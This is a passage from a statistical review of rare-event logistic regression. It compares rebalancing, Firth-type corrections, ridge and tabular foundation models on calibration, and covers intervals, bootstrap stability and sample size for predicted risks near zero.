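The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. For logistic regression in that setting, the median score was 0.02 without rebalancing and between 0.15 and 0.19 with it. Predicting zero for everyone also scores 0.02, so the Brier score shows that rebalancing made the predictions worse but is little evidence of whether the original model was useful. After Carriero and colleagues refitted the intercepts, all methods had similar scores.

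Rebalancing did help some other algorithms. At a 2% event rate, all four methods improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked cases. In a few scenarios, these algorithms were also slightly better calibrated after undersampling and a refitted intercept than without rebalancing. But two algorithms designed for imbalanced data, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, ranked cases worse than plain logistic regression at every event rate.

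In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (2024), Piccininni and colleagues used simulations and data from the International Stroke Trial to study logistic regression and tree-based models. They too found very poor calibration after resampling, and they propose a formula to correct predictions from models trained on balanced data.

Real clinical data agree closely with the theory. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. The table compares the calibration intercepts of three of their logistic regressions with the value that prior correction implies, −log((1 − τ)/τ).

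| Outcome | Event rate | Implied by theory | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Elevated ketones | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |

Across all the models, the median change in the c-statistic was between −0.002 and −0.01. The clearest gain was for a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its c-statistic from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

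Oddly, their logistic regression for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 even without resampling. Balancing the classes at its event rate of about 3% would produce an intercept near −3.5, so the original model may already have used balanced class weights.

Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes and suggest that a milder ratio, such as one event to four non-events, might do less harm. At a true event rate of 1%, that ratio would still multiply the odds of an event by about 25.

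### Classifying cases or estimating probabilities

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* argues that models fitted to resampled data could still be useful when the task is only to tell high-risk cases from low-risk ones, even though they overestimated risk. In its case study, resampling increased sensitivity, the share of events that the model flags.

Lowering the cut-off achieves the same thing as rebalancing without distorting the probabilities. By the formula for prior correction, a 50% prediction from balanced data corresponds to the base rate in the original data. Using a 50% cut-off after rebalancing is therefore almost the same as using the base rate as the cut-off without rebalancing.

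van den Goorbergh and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. With a cut-off of 50%, maximum likelihood on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and correctly cleared 96% of the women with benign tumours. Lowering the cut-off to the base rate of 19.2% in the training data, or rebalancing and keeping the cut-off at 50%, gave a sensitivity of 69% to 75% and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign cases.

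Choosing an explicit cut-off also makes the analyst decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Balancing a data set with a 1% event rate and using a 50% cut-off means accepting up to 99 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. That could be reasonable for a cheap follow-up test but not for surgery, and an analyst who rebalances by habit accepts it without considering the trade-off. In the ovarian data, applying a cut-off of 30% or more to the rebalanced models' inflated probabilities was worse than treating nobody.

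The argument for rebalancing is stronger when there are about as many features as cases. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study such data, in which separation is common, and focus on the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training case. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches this boundary on separated data if the software keeps iterating.

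In one simulation, Lyu and colleagues used 10,000 cases and 4,000 features, with 15% of the cases in the rare class. On new data, the logits of each class followed a normal curve. On the training data, the same curve was cut off at the margin, and the cases that would have fallen beyond it, including more than half of the rare class, lay exactly on it. The perfect fit to the training data therefore hid many more potential errors in the rare class than in the common one, and accuracy on new data fell most for the rare class. They found the same pattern in genetic, image and text data, including 6,377 film reviews of which 2% were negative. In their theory, calibration also worsens as the imbalance grows.

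Class weights have little effect when the data are separated and fitting continues long enough. Once a case is well on the correct side, multiplying its loss by 99 is equivalent to lowering its logit by 4.6, a shift that matters less as the logits grow. Lyu and colleagues instead rebalance the margin, keeping the boundary farther from the rare class than from the common one, and show that this is crucial for limiting the drop in accuracy on the rare class.

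In a linear model, giving the rare class a larger share of the margin changes only the intercept. The direction with the widest gap between the classes is the same however the gap is divided, so the boundary moves towards the common class without rotating. This amounts to changing the cut-off, which can greatly improve classification but does not change the ranking of cases or make the probabilities trustworthy.

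### How many non-events are worth keeping

Undersampling is easier to justify when collecting or processing non-events takes a lot of time or money. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied what happens when the number of events stays fixed and the number of non-events grows without limit. In one example, a single event has x = 1 and the non-events follow a standard normal distribution. The slope is 1.57 with 10 non-events, 1.07 with 100, 1.01 with 1,000 and 1.0003 with 100,000. The intercept falls by about log 10 = 2.3 for each tenfold increase in non-events.

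The limit of 1 is the value of x for the one event. If that event had instead had x = 2, the slope would have approached 2, and adding non-events cannot reduce this uncertainty. With several events and normally distributed non-events, the limiting slopes depend on the events only through their average features. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active. Replacing all the active compounds with a single one at their average changed the intercept greatly but the slopes very little, and the old and new linear predictors had a correlation of 0.9999.

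The result does not always hold. As the number of non-events grows, the slope can shrink to zero if the non-events have very heavy tails, and it grows without limit if the average event lies outside their range. Owen also notes that logistic regression is likely to work poorly when the events form two distant clusters, since their average may resemble neither cluster.

Undersampling makes slope estimates less precise. Wang's theorems imply that, for a feature with little effect, keeping k non-events per event multiplies the variance of the slope by about 1 + 1/k, compared with keeping all the non-events.

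| Non-events kept per event | Variance of the slope | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 41% |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 22% |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 10% |
| 25 | 1.04 times | 2% |

Discarding non-events loses more information when effects are strong. Wang simulated 100,000 cases with about 400 events and a slope of 1. Cutting the non-events to roughly the number of events lost a significant amount of information, but keeping more than a tenth of the non-events, or about 25 per event, was almost as good as keeping them all.

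Duplicating events adds computation and can make the estimates less precise. If each event gets a random number of extra copies, averaging m, some events count more than others by chance. Even with weights that correct for the duplication, this multiplies the variance by 1 + m/(1 + m)², which peaks at 1.25 when m = 1.

King and Zeng recommend collecting every available event and usually no more than two to five non-events for each. A researcher can start with equal numbers of both and add non-events until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. In their data on war, five non-events per event would reduce the number of records from 303,814 to about 6,250, and the money saved could pay for better measurements of each pair of countries. Dropping non-events has little benefit if they are already in the data set and the model fits in seconds.

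## Which method predicts best in comparisons?

No method is best on every measure. With few events, ridge usually has the smallest average error in its predicted risks, but its calibration slope varies most from sample to sample. Firth's correction gives the least biased coefficients, but without FLIC or FLAC its average predicted risk doesn't match the observed event rate.

| Aim | Best results in comparisons | Main reservation |
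|---|---|---|
| Coefficients with little bias | Firth's correction | Ridge has a smaller total error |
| Average risk | Any method with an unpenalised intercept, including FLIC, FLAC and ridge | The observed event rate is itself uncertain |
| Individual risks, smallest average error | Ridge | One fit may be far too timid or too extreme |
| Individual risks, steadier fits | FLAC and fixed priors | Still too extreme when effects are weak |
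| Ranking of cases | Ridge, or methods that drop features if most are noise | The gains are usually small |

### Ten methods in 45 scenarios

Puhr and colleagues ran the most detailed test of Firth's variants. They simulated samples of 500, 1,400 and 3,000 cases with event rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and kept the combinations with more than 20 expected events. Their models had ten features: four continuous, four yes-or-no and two with three ordered levels. The features had either no effect or weak or strong effects, which were all positive or mixed in sign. A yes-or-no feature changed the odds by a factor of 1.4 when effects were weak and 2 when strong. This made 45 scenarios, each with 1,000 data sets.

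The table gives their results for samples of 3,000 cases with a 1% event rate and effects of mixed sign. Each sample has about 30 events, or three per feature. The errors are root mean squared errors of the predicted risks, in percentage points, with standard deviations across data sets in brackets.

| Method | Excess in mean prediction, weak effects | Error, weak effects | Error, strong effects | Calibration slope, weak effects | Calibration slope, strong effects |
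|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 0.84 | 1.37 | 0.51 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.20) |
| Firth | 17.9% | 0.97 | 1.44 | 0.45 (0.14) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| FLIC | 0% | 0.82 | 1.30 | 0.52 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.21) |
| FLAC | 0% | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.58 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.25) |
| log-F(1,1) | 0% | 0.82 | 1.34 | 0.52 (0.18) | 0.86 (0.21) |
| Cauchy | 0.3% | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.54 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.22) |
| Ridge | 0% | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.35 (0.81) | 1.11 (0.40) |
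| π + C | 35.9% | 1.14 | 1.56 | 0.40 (0.12) | 0.73 (0.14) |

Firth's excess of 17.9% matches the earlier formula, since (30 + 5.5)/(3,000 + 11) is 1.179%. The excess is about as large as the chance error in the event rate, because a count of 30 events has a standard error of about 5.5, or 18%. Unlike chance error, which can go in either direction, Firth's error is always upward when events are rare.

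The weighted average that King and Zeng preferred, π + C, had the largest error in almost every scenario. The alternative, π − C, gave impossible predictions in 17 scenarios, the lowest being −2%. Puhr and colleagues caution that which of the two predicts better depends on the setting, because π + C did better when they tried a balanced outcome.

FLIC changes only Firth's intercept, so the two methods should have equal calibration slopes under the usual definition, based on the linear predictor. But the reported slopes differ, roughly in proportion to how much Firth's method inflates the predictions. Puhr and colleagues therefore probably regressed the outcomes on the predicted probabilities. This would give the highest predictions more influence, which would affect how to read the last two columns.

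Their comparison also excluded separated data sets, which made up at most 4 of the 1,000 in any scenario. It therefore doesn't reflect an advantage of Firth's correction, which gives finite estimates where maximum likelihood gives none.

### How the smallest error can come with an unreliable slope

Ridge had the smallest prediction error in 44 of the 45 scenarios. But it also overestimated small risks, underestimated large ones and had the most variable calibration slopes. Both can be true because prediction error and calibration slope measure different kinds of mistakes.

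Suppose half of all patients have a true risk of 0.6% and the other half 1.4%. The table compares possible fits, all with the correct mean of 1%, using the usual definition of the calibration slope.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Error in percentage points | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.3% and 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.6% and 1.4% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9% and 1.1% | 0.30 | 4.2 |
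| 0.99% and 1.01% | 0.39 | 42 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.40 | none |

However much ridge shrinks the forecasts, the error cannot exceed 0.40 points, which is the error of forecasting 1% for everyone, but the calibration slope has no upper limit. Forecasts that are too extreme can have an error above 0.40 points, even though their slope cannot fall below zero.

One method could forecast 0.99% and 1.01% in half of all samples, and 0.3% and 1.7% in the rest, for a root mean squared error of 0.35 points. Another could always forecast 0.1% and 1.9%, for an error of 0.50 points. The first method has the smaller error, even though its slope is 42 in half of the samples and 0.49 in the rest, while the second method's slope is always 0.29.

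Whether this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. If doctors treat patients with a risk above 1.2%, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.7% lead to the right decision for everyone. Forecasts of 0.9% and 1.1% have the same error but leave the whole high-risk group untreated.

The standard deviations in Puhr and colleagues' table somewhat exaggerate how much less stable ridge's calibration slope was than the other methods', because a slope can rise further above 1 than it can fall below it. With weak effects, the standard deviation of ridge's slope was 60% of its mean, compared with about 34% for FLAC and 33% for maximum likelihood. Ridge was still the least stable, but maximum likelihood's predictions were consistently spread about twice as widely as they should have been.

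### Coefficients and a surgical example

Firth's correction had the smallest bias in coefficients in 28 of the 36 scenarios with real effects, but ridge had the smallest total error (root mean squared error) in 38 of all 45 scenarios. In the setting with 30 events and weak effects, the average bias was 0.006 per standard deviation of a feature for Firth's correction and 0.104 for ridge, while the root mean squared error was 0.213 for Firth's correction and 0.154 for ridge.

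Ridge's advantage disappears when a researcher needs confidence intervals. The other methods' 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 93.9% to 96% of the time. Ridge's intervals were too wide when features had no effect and too narrow when effects were moderate or large. Puhr and colleagues therefore recommend ridge for minimising error, and FLAC or the Cauchy prior when intervals matter. They slightly prefer FLAC to the Cauchy prior because recoding the features does not change FLAC's predictions.

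They also applied the methods to 440 heart operations at a hospital in Jena, Germany. Sixteen patients (3.6%) had complications where the surgeons had inserted tubes into the blood vessels: 8 of the 90 who had conventional surgical access and 8 of the 350 treated with a device that closes the artery. The models adjusted for four other features, which left 3.2 events per variable.

| Method | Odds ratio, conventional access against device | 95% interval | Excess in mean prediction |
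|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.66 | 1.89–16.95 | 0% |
| Firth with multiplier 0.1 | 5.61 | 1.90–17.35 | 3.1% |
| Firth | 5.38 | 1.88–15.97 | 15% |
| FLIC | 5.38 | 1.88–15.97 | 0% |
| FLAC | 4.93 | 1.73–14.47 | 0% |
| log-F(1,1) | 4.99 | 1.73–14.91 | 0% |
| Cauchy | 4.88 | 2.81–8.48 | 0.3% |
| Ridge | 3.10 | 2.07–4.64 | 0% |

With π + C, the mean prediction was 30.1% too high, and one patient without a complication had a predicted risk of 33.9%, the highest from any method.

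Every method favours the device, but the two shortest intervals look too narrow. The four counts alone give the log odds ratio a standard error of about 0.51, while the Cauchy interval implies 0.28. A prior with scale 2.5 is far too weak to add that much information, so the published Cauchy interval is probably wrong. Puhr and colleagues advise against the simple formula they used for the ridge intervals.

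Across the methods, the predicted risk for a typical patient with diabetes ranged from 1.3% to 2% with the device and from 6.1% to 8.2% without it. The prediction therefore depended less on the method than on the choice of access, even with only 16 events.

Doerken, Avalos and colleagues (2019), in *Penalized logistic regression with low prevalence exposures beyond high dimensional settings*, studied rare features and a common outcome. Their data covered 234 medicines and 50,728 French drivers involved in accidents. The outcome was whether a driver was responsible for the accident, and just over half were. Each of the 117 rarest medicines was taken by fewer than one driver in 1,000. Maximum likelihood estimates were reasonable for medicines above that level of use and often heavily biased for those below it.

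Doerken and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets of 10,000 people with 50 rare features, five of which had real effects. Firth's correction and boosting, which builds a model through many small updates, each to one coefficient, had the lowest mean squared errors. The lasso picked out the rarest real risk factor in 17% of data sets, more often than any other method, but it also picked features of similar rarity with no effect 24% of the time. Only one person in 20,000 had the rarest real risk factor, so about 60% of samples of 10,000 would contain nobody with it and most of the others just one person, too few for any method to learn its effect. The study did not compare predicted risks, so its results support Firth's correction only for estimating coefficients.

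### What changes the order of the methods

The methods differ less as the number of events grows. With weak effects and 3,000 observations, Puhr and colleagues found that ridge's error was 20% below FLAC's with 30 events, 11% below with 60 and 3% below with 150. Over the same range, the calibration slope of maximum likelihood rose from 0.51 to 0.86.

Ridge gains most when the features have no effect, because the best forecast is then the base rate. With 30 events, its error was 52% lower than FLAC's when the features had no effect, but only 2% lower when their effects were strong.

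Rahman and Sultana, in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, found the same dependence. They used five features, an event rate of about 15% and 1,000 data sets per scenario. These are the mean calibration slopes, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Weak effects, 10 events | Weak effects, 50 events | Strong effects, 10 events | Strong effects, 50 events |
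|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.37 (0.28) | 0.80 (0.29) | 0.66 (0.30) | 0.93 (0.17) |
| Firth | 0.41 (0.30) | 0.81 (0.29) | 0.83 (0.31) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| log-F(1,1) | 0.38 (0.28) | 0.80 (0.28) | 0.78 (0.27) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| log-F(2,2) | 0.42 (0.30) | 0.81 (0.29) | 0.89 (0.27) | 0.98 (0.17) |
| Ridge | 1.03 (0.85) | 1.08 (0.50) | 1.25 (0.74) | 1.02 (0.16) |

Firth's correction and the log-F priors help noticeably when effects are strong and events are few. They barely help when effects are weak, because weak effects need far more shrinkage than these methods apply. With 10 events and weak effects, the mean prediction was 17.8% with Firth's correction and 15.4% with log-F(1,1), compared with a true mean of 15.2%.

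Rahman and Sultana recommend log-F(1,1), partly because ridge failed to converge in up to 40% of data sets. Ridge has a finite solution for any λ above zero, so the failures must have come from the software or the search for λ. Rahman and Sultana averaged each method's results over the data sets where it converged, so the ridge results with 10 events leave out the data sets where ridge failed. This may have inflated ridge's c-statistic, which was 0.63 with weak effects, compared with 0.61 for the other methods. With strong effects, every method had a c-statistic of 0.83.

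Ridge keeps every feature, which hurts its predictions when most are useless. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015) simulated seven independent features, only one of which had an effect. With three events per variable, the root mean squared error was 9.1 percentage points for maximum likelihood, 7.5 for ridge, 5.2 for the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, and 2.4 for a Bayesian method that assumes each coefficient is either close to zero or substantial. The c-statistic was 0.768 for both maximum likelihood and ridge, and about 0.79 for the methods that drop features.

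The lasso's advantage over ridge reverses when useful features are correlated. In another simulation, all seven features affected the outcome, and four of them had pairwise correlations of 0.8. Ridge's error was 6.5 points, against 7.5 for the lasso and 9.4 for maximum likelihood. The lasso tends to keep some of a correlated group and drop the rest, and it kept all four correlated features in only 30% of data sets. Ridge spreads the effect over the whole group, which averages out some of the noise.

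Pavlou and colleagues found that the elastic net and the Bayesian method performed well in all these situations, although the Bayesian method needed careful tuning. Firth's correction improved on maximum likelihood but predicted worse than the other shrinkage methods and still overfitted.

They then tested how well the methods predicted blood clots within five years in real patients with a thickened heart muscle. The models had 15 coefficients and were developed on data from 2,082 patients with 75 events. The validation data came from other hospitals and covered 2,739 patients with 97 events.

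| Method | Calibration slope (standard error) | c-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.704 | 0.03396 |
| Ridge | 1.27 (0.18) | 0.724 | 0.03357 |
| Lasso | 1.23 (0.17) | 0.718 | 0.03359 |
| Elastic net | 1.22 (0.17) | 0.723 | 0.03358 |

Predicting 3.5%, the validation group's own event rate, for everyone would have scored 0.03416. Ridge improved on that by 1.7% and maximum likelihood by 0.6%, so ridge's gain over maximum likelihood was large relative to what the features could predict but tiny in absolute terms. The 97 events are too few to show whether maximum likelihood's slope or ridge's was closer to 1.

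### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly confirm that the right amount of shrinkage depends on effects the analyst does not know. *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2025) compared maximum likelihood, Firth's correction, ridge with λ = 2, and a Bayesian model that estimates a separate penalty for each feature so that strong features can be shrunk less.

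Ridge with λ = 2 generally predicted somewhat better than Firth's correction, but it shrank too much when effects were strong. The Bayesian model was better calibrated and had smaller errors than Firth's correction when effects were weak, and it performed about as well otherwise. That makes it promising for an analyst who cannot guess the size of the effects. However, van de Wiel and colleagues used only 50 training sets per setting, each with 100 cases and a 50% event rate, so the result may not carry over to rare events.

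A simpler remedy is to fit by maximum likelihood and multiply all the slopes by one factor. A popular formula sets this factor to 1 − Q/LR, where Q is the number of slopes and LR is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with no features. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested the formula in 14,156 simulated scenarios. It tended to shrink too little when the features predicted well and too much when they predicted poorly. Its median absolute bias was 0.032, compared with 0.007 for a factor estimated by bootstrapping. In small samples, even the bootstrap factor varied too much to guarantee good calibration in any single sample.

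Ridge overshrinks less with more data. In an example from *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, its expected calibration slope was 1.80 with 75 patients and 1.10 with 456. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reports an example in which every shrinkage method made the slope more variable than maximum likelihood did, but also raised the probability of acceptable calibration.

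**Tabular foundation models** are neural networks pretrained on many simulated data tables. Given a new data set, they predict a risk for each new case without fitting any coefficients. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of them with FLIC in a preregistered simulation. Its 48 main scenarios had event rates of 3%, 10% or 30% and between 200 and 3,000 patients. Only a quarter of the scenarios used a logistic model that was linear in the features.

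The main measure was the average gap between a prediction and the true risk of patients with similar predictions. One of the models, TabPFN-3.5, matched FLIC within the chosen margin in 44 scenarios and beat it in 4. Those 4 scenarios all had 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events, and FLIC was badly overconfident in them. The margins were so wide that even the true risks counted as no better than FLIC's predictions in 12 scenarios. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that predicts the true base rate for every patient.

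Another model, TabICLv2, gave predictions about a fifth too low at a 3% event rate with 3,000 patients. Its default settings divide every logit by 0.9, which alone would turn a 3% prediction into 2.1%. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found that TabPFN's predictions also lean towards the more common outcome as the imbalance grows. Ebrahim did not see this bias in TabPFN-3.5, whose average predictions were as accurate as FLIC's at a 3% event rate with 1,000 or more patients.

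No method was reliable at a 3% event rate, even with 3,000 patients and about 90 events. Ebrahim counted a fit as acceptable if its mean prediction was within 0.3 points of the truth and its calibration intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their ideal values. FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each gave an acceptable fit in only 35% to 50% of samples, and TabICLv2 did so in 1% to 3%.

### What the simulations leave out for forecasting

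Most of these studies generate outcomes from a logistic model, fit a model of the same form and test it on cases from the same population. Many copy their features from medical data. Someone forecasting wars or loan defaults can't be sure that the model's form is right or that future cases will resemble the sample.

Using the wrong model form may do limited harm to estimates of average risk. Hashibe and colleagues repeated their simulations with two kinds of misspecified model and reached similar conclusions about Firth's correction, FLIC and FLAC. Ebrahim's non-linear scenarios also suggest that FLIC can stay about as well calibrated as more flexible methods. Neither result shows that a linear model predicts the right risk for an unusual individual case.

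A change in the event rate can cause larger errors than the choice of method. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, every method that matched the old rate would be wrong by one percentage point on average, which is more than the gap between any two methods in Puhr and colleagues' table. On real clinical data, none of Ebrahim's models withstood a change in event rate between populations. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients largely corrected the problem, but 100 patients were too few. In one simulated setting with a 10% event rate, refitting on 100 raised TabPFN-3.5's calibration error from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

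There is little evidence from outside medicine. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found foundation models competitive on 14 sets of loan data. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* used Firth's correction with an adjusted intercept to model rare public reactions to a typhoon in China. The model's predictions were weak and poorly calibrated on videos the researchers had not used to fit it.

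Predicting for whole groups left out of the fit is a harder test than those in the simulations, which draw every case independently. Real events often share a cause, as when one recession leads many borrowers to default. Thirty such defaults may provide little more information about the next recession than one default would.

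## How far can a predicted probability near zero be trusted?

The reliability of a predicted probability near zero depends mainly on how many comparable cases were used to estimate it, which can't be determined from the prediction alone. One event in 100 cases and 100 events in 10,000 both give an estimate of 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4% in the smaller sample and from about 0.8% to 1.2% in the larger one.

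### What zero events can rule out

If n independent cases all have risk p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3/n.

| Cases without an event | 95% upper bound for the risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

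In the separated sample of 100 cases used earlier, none of the 20 cases with x = 0 had the event. Cross-validated ridge predicted a risk of 1 in 8.9 million for them and Firth's correction predicted 2.4%, but the 20 outcomes alone are compatible with any risk up to 13.9%. It would take about 27 million such cases without an event to support a risk as low as the ridge prediction.

Chang solves the formula for the number of event-free cases needed to justify a claim that the risk is below ε. With a 5% error rate, that number is log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up, which gives 299 cases for a risk below 1%. If one event occurs, the same claim requires 473 cases.

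These numbers assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance. An analyst who keeps collecting cases until 299 in a row have no event will eventually get such a run even if the true risk is 2%, after about 21,000 cases on average. For continuous monitoring, Chang recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the analyst checks them.

A regression model can give a tighter bound than the group's own cases alone, because it also uses the trend across other cases. The tighter bound is reliable only if that trend holds for the group.

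### Why Wald intervals fail for large coefficients

Most software reports a Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works when the log-likelihood is close to a parabola around its maximum, which is not the case for large coefficients.

In *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, Yee (2020) analyses an example from Hauck and Donner's 1977 paper. One group has 25 events in 100 cases, and the number of events in a second group of 100 varies. The next table compares the Wald ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) with the square root of the likelihood ratio statistic. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting the event probability differ between the groups.

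| Events in the second group | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Wald ratio | Root of the likelihood ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 91 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The difference between the groups grows with every row, but the Wald ratio falls after 91 events. By the Wald test, 99 events in the second group are weaker evidence of a difference than 75. This is the Hauck–Donner effect, and the near-zero Wald ratio for the Philadelphia 76ers was an extreme case of it. It occurs because the software calculates the standard error at the estimate, and that error grows faster than the coefficient as the fitted probability approaches zero or one.

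In the Hauck-Donner effect, the Wald statistic shrinks as the estimated coefficient moves further from zero. Yee proves that in a two-by-two table this requires a log odds ratio of at least 2, an odds ratio of about 7.4. The R package VGAM can check a fitted model for the effect, and the likelihood ratio test avoids it here.

### Profile penalised likelihood intervals

A profile interval follows the actual shape of the log-likelihood instead of assuming a parabola. With Firth's correction, the steps are:

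1. Fit the model and record the maximum of the penalised log-likelihood.
2. Fix one coefficient at a different value and maximise again over all the others.
3. Keep that value in the interval if the maximum has fallen by no more than 1.92, which is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.
4. Move the fixed value outwards in each direction until the fall is exactly 1.92.

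To get an interval for one person's risk, first subtract that person's feature values from everyone's. The intercept is then that person's logit, so the same steps applied to the intercept give the limits. These are the results for the separated sample:

| | Firth's estimate | 95% Wald interval | 95% profile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.70 | −1.26 to 4.65 | −0.44 to 6.57 |
| Risk for x = 0 | 2.4% | 0.14% to 30% | 0.02% to 15% |

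With no events at x = 0, the data barely limit how steep the slope could be, so the profile interval extends much further up than down. Its upper limit for the risk is also more sensible than 30%, since a group with a 30% risk would have no events in 20 cases less than 0.1% of the time.

In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations with continuous features, 90% profile intervals around Firth's estimates contained the true slope 89.2% to 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% to 92.9% for Wald intervals around maximum likelihood estimates. The profile intervals were about 4% narrower with 6 to 10 events per variable.

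Neither kind of interval can keep its stated coverage for every possible true value. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a given set of features allows only finitely many patterns of outcomes, and so only finitely many estimates. If every estimate and standard error is finite, there is a limit to how far the intervals extend, and none of them contains a true value beyond it.

In the group of 20, the profile interval's lower limit is smallest when there are no events. It is then 0.02%, or about 1 in 5,200, so the interval misses a true risk of 1 in 10,000 in every possible sample. The Wald interval misses every risk below about 1 in 730. The lower limit is above zero here only because of the penalty, since the unpenalized likelihood is highest at a risk of zero. For a group with no events, it is safer to report only the upper limit.

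### Refitting on bootstrap samples

These intervals assume that the analyst chose the model in advance. If the data also determined which features to keep or how strong a penalty to use, those choices add uncertainty. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend a check that includes them:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the original data, with replacement.
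2. Repeat every modelling step on it, including any selection of features and tuning of λ.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each person in the original data.
4. Do this at least 200 times, then plot each person's new predictions against the original one.

They tried this on data from 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. With seven features and all the patients, the refitted predictions differed from the original ones by 0.27 percentage points on average. With a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 3 percentage points. The next table shows how widely individual predictions varied in the smaller samples. In the models with 27 features, 20 of the features are pure noise.

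| Model | Patients (deaths) | Original prediction | Range after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, 7 features | 300 (21) | 50% | 10% to 80% |
| Lasso, 7 features | 752 (53) | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| Unpenalised, 27 features | 752 (53) | 30% | 5% to 70% |
| Lasso, 27 features | 752 (53) | 30% | 10% to 60% |

Predictions near zero look stable on a plot of probabilities because 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% all lie along its bottom edge. Plotting the logits is better for a rare event, because a tenfold change in risk then covers about the same distance at any low level.

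The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty for a group with no events, because it only resamples the observed data and so the group has no events in any bootstrap sample. For the 20 cases with x = 0, 95% of refits by Firth's method would predict a risk between about 1.7% and 3.8%. This range is narrow because it reflects only how many of these cases each bootstrap sample happens to contain. The profile interval, which allows for the chance of having seen no events, runs from 0.02% to 15%.

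If a group has only one event, about 37% of bootstrap samples leave that event out, and maximum likelihood then usually predicts a risk of zero for the group. The bootstrap therefore shows how much the predicted risk depends on a single event, but for a group with no events, an upper bound on the risk based on the number of cases is more useful.

When a predicted risk is close to a decision threshold, even modest uncertainty can leave the decision unsettled. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model gave 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap models was 4.7%, which would reverse the decision. Averaging over uncertain coefficients often raises low risks, as explained earlier, but here most of the bootstrap models predicted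 a lower risk than the original, with a median of 4.3%.

### How many events are enough?

The popular minimum of ten events per variable ignores the base rate and how well the features predict the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019) replace it with three requirements in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. In their examples, a model for diagnosing Chagas disease needs at least 4.8 events per coefficient, while a model for recurrent blood clots needs at least 23.

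The main requirement is that the slopes should need no more than 10% shrinkage. It uses the formula mentioned earlier, in which the expected shrinkage factor S is 1 − Q/LR for a model with Q slopes. LR can be written in terms of the sample size and the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the features improve the fit. Solving for the sample size gives

n = Q / [(S − 1) log(1 − R²/S)]

where R² is the value the analyst expects in new data. For a yes-or-no outcome its maximum is well below 1, and it falls with the base rate, from 0.75 at 50% to about 0.11 at 1%.

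Suppose the base rate is 1%, the model has ten slopes, and the analyst expects an R² of 0.0159, which is 15% of its maximum.

| Requirement | People | Expected events |
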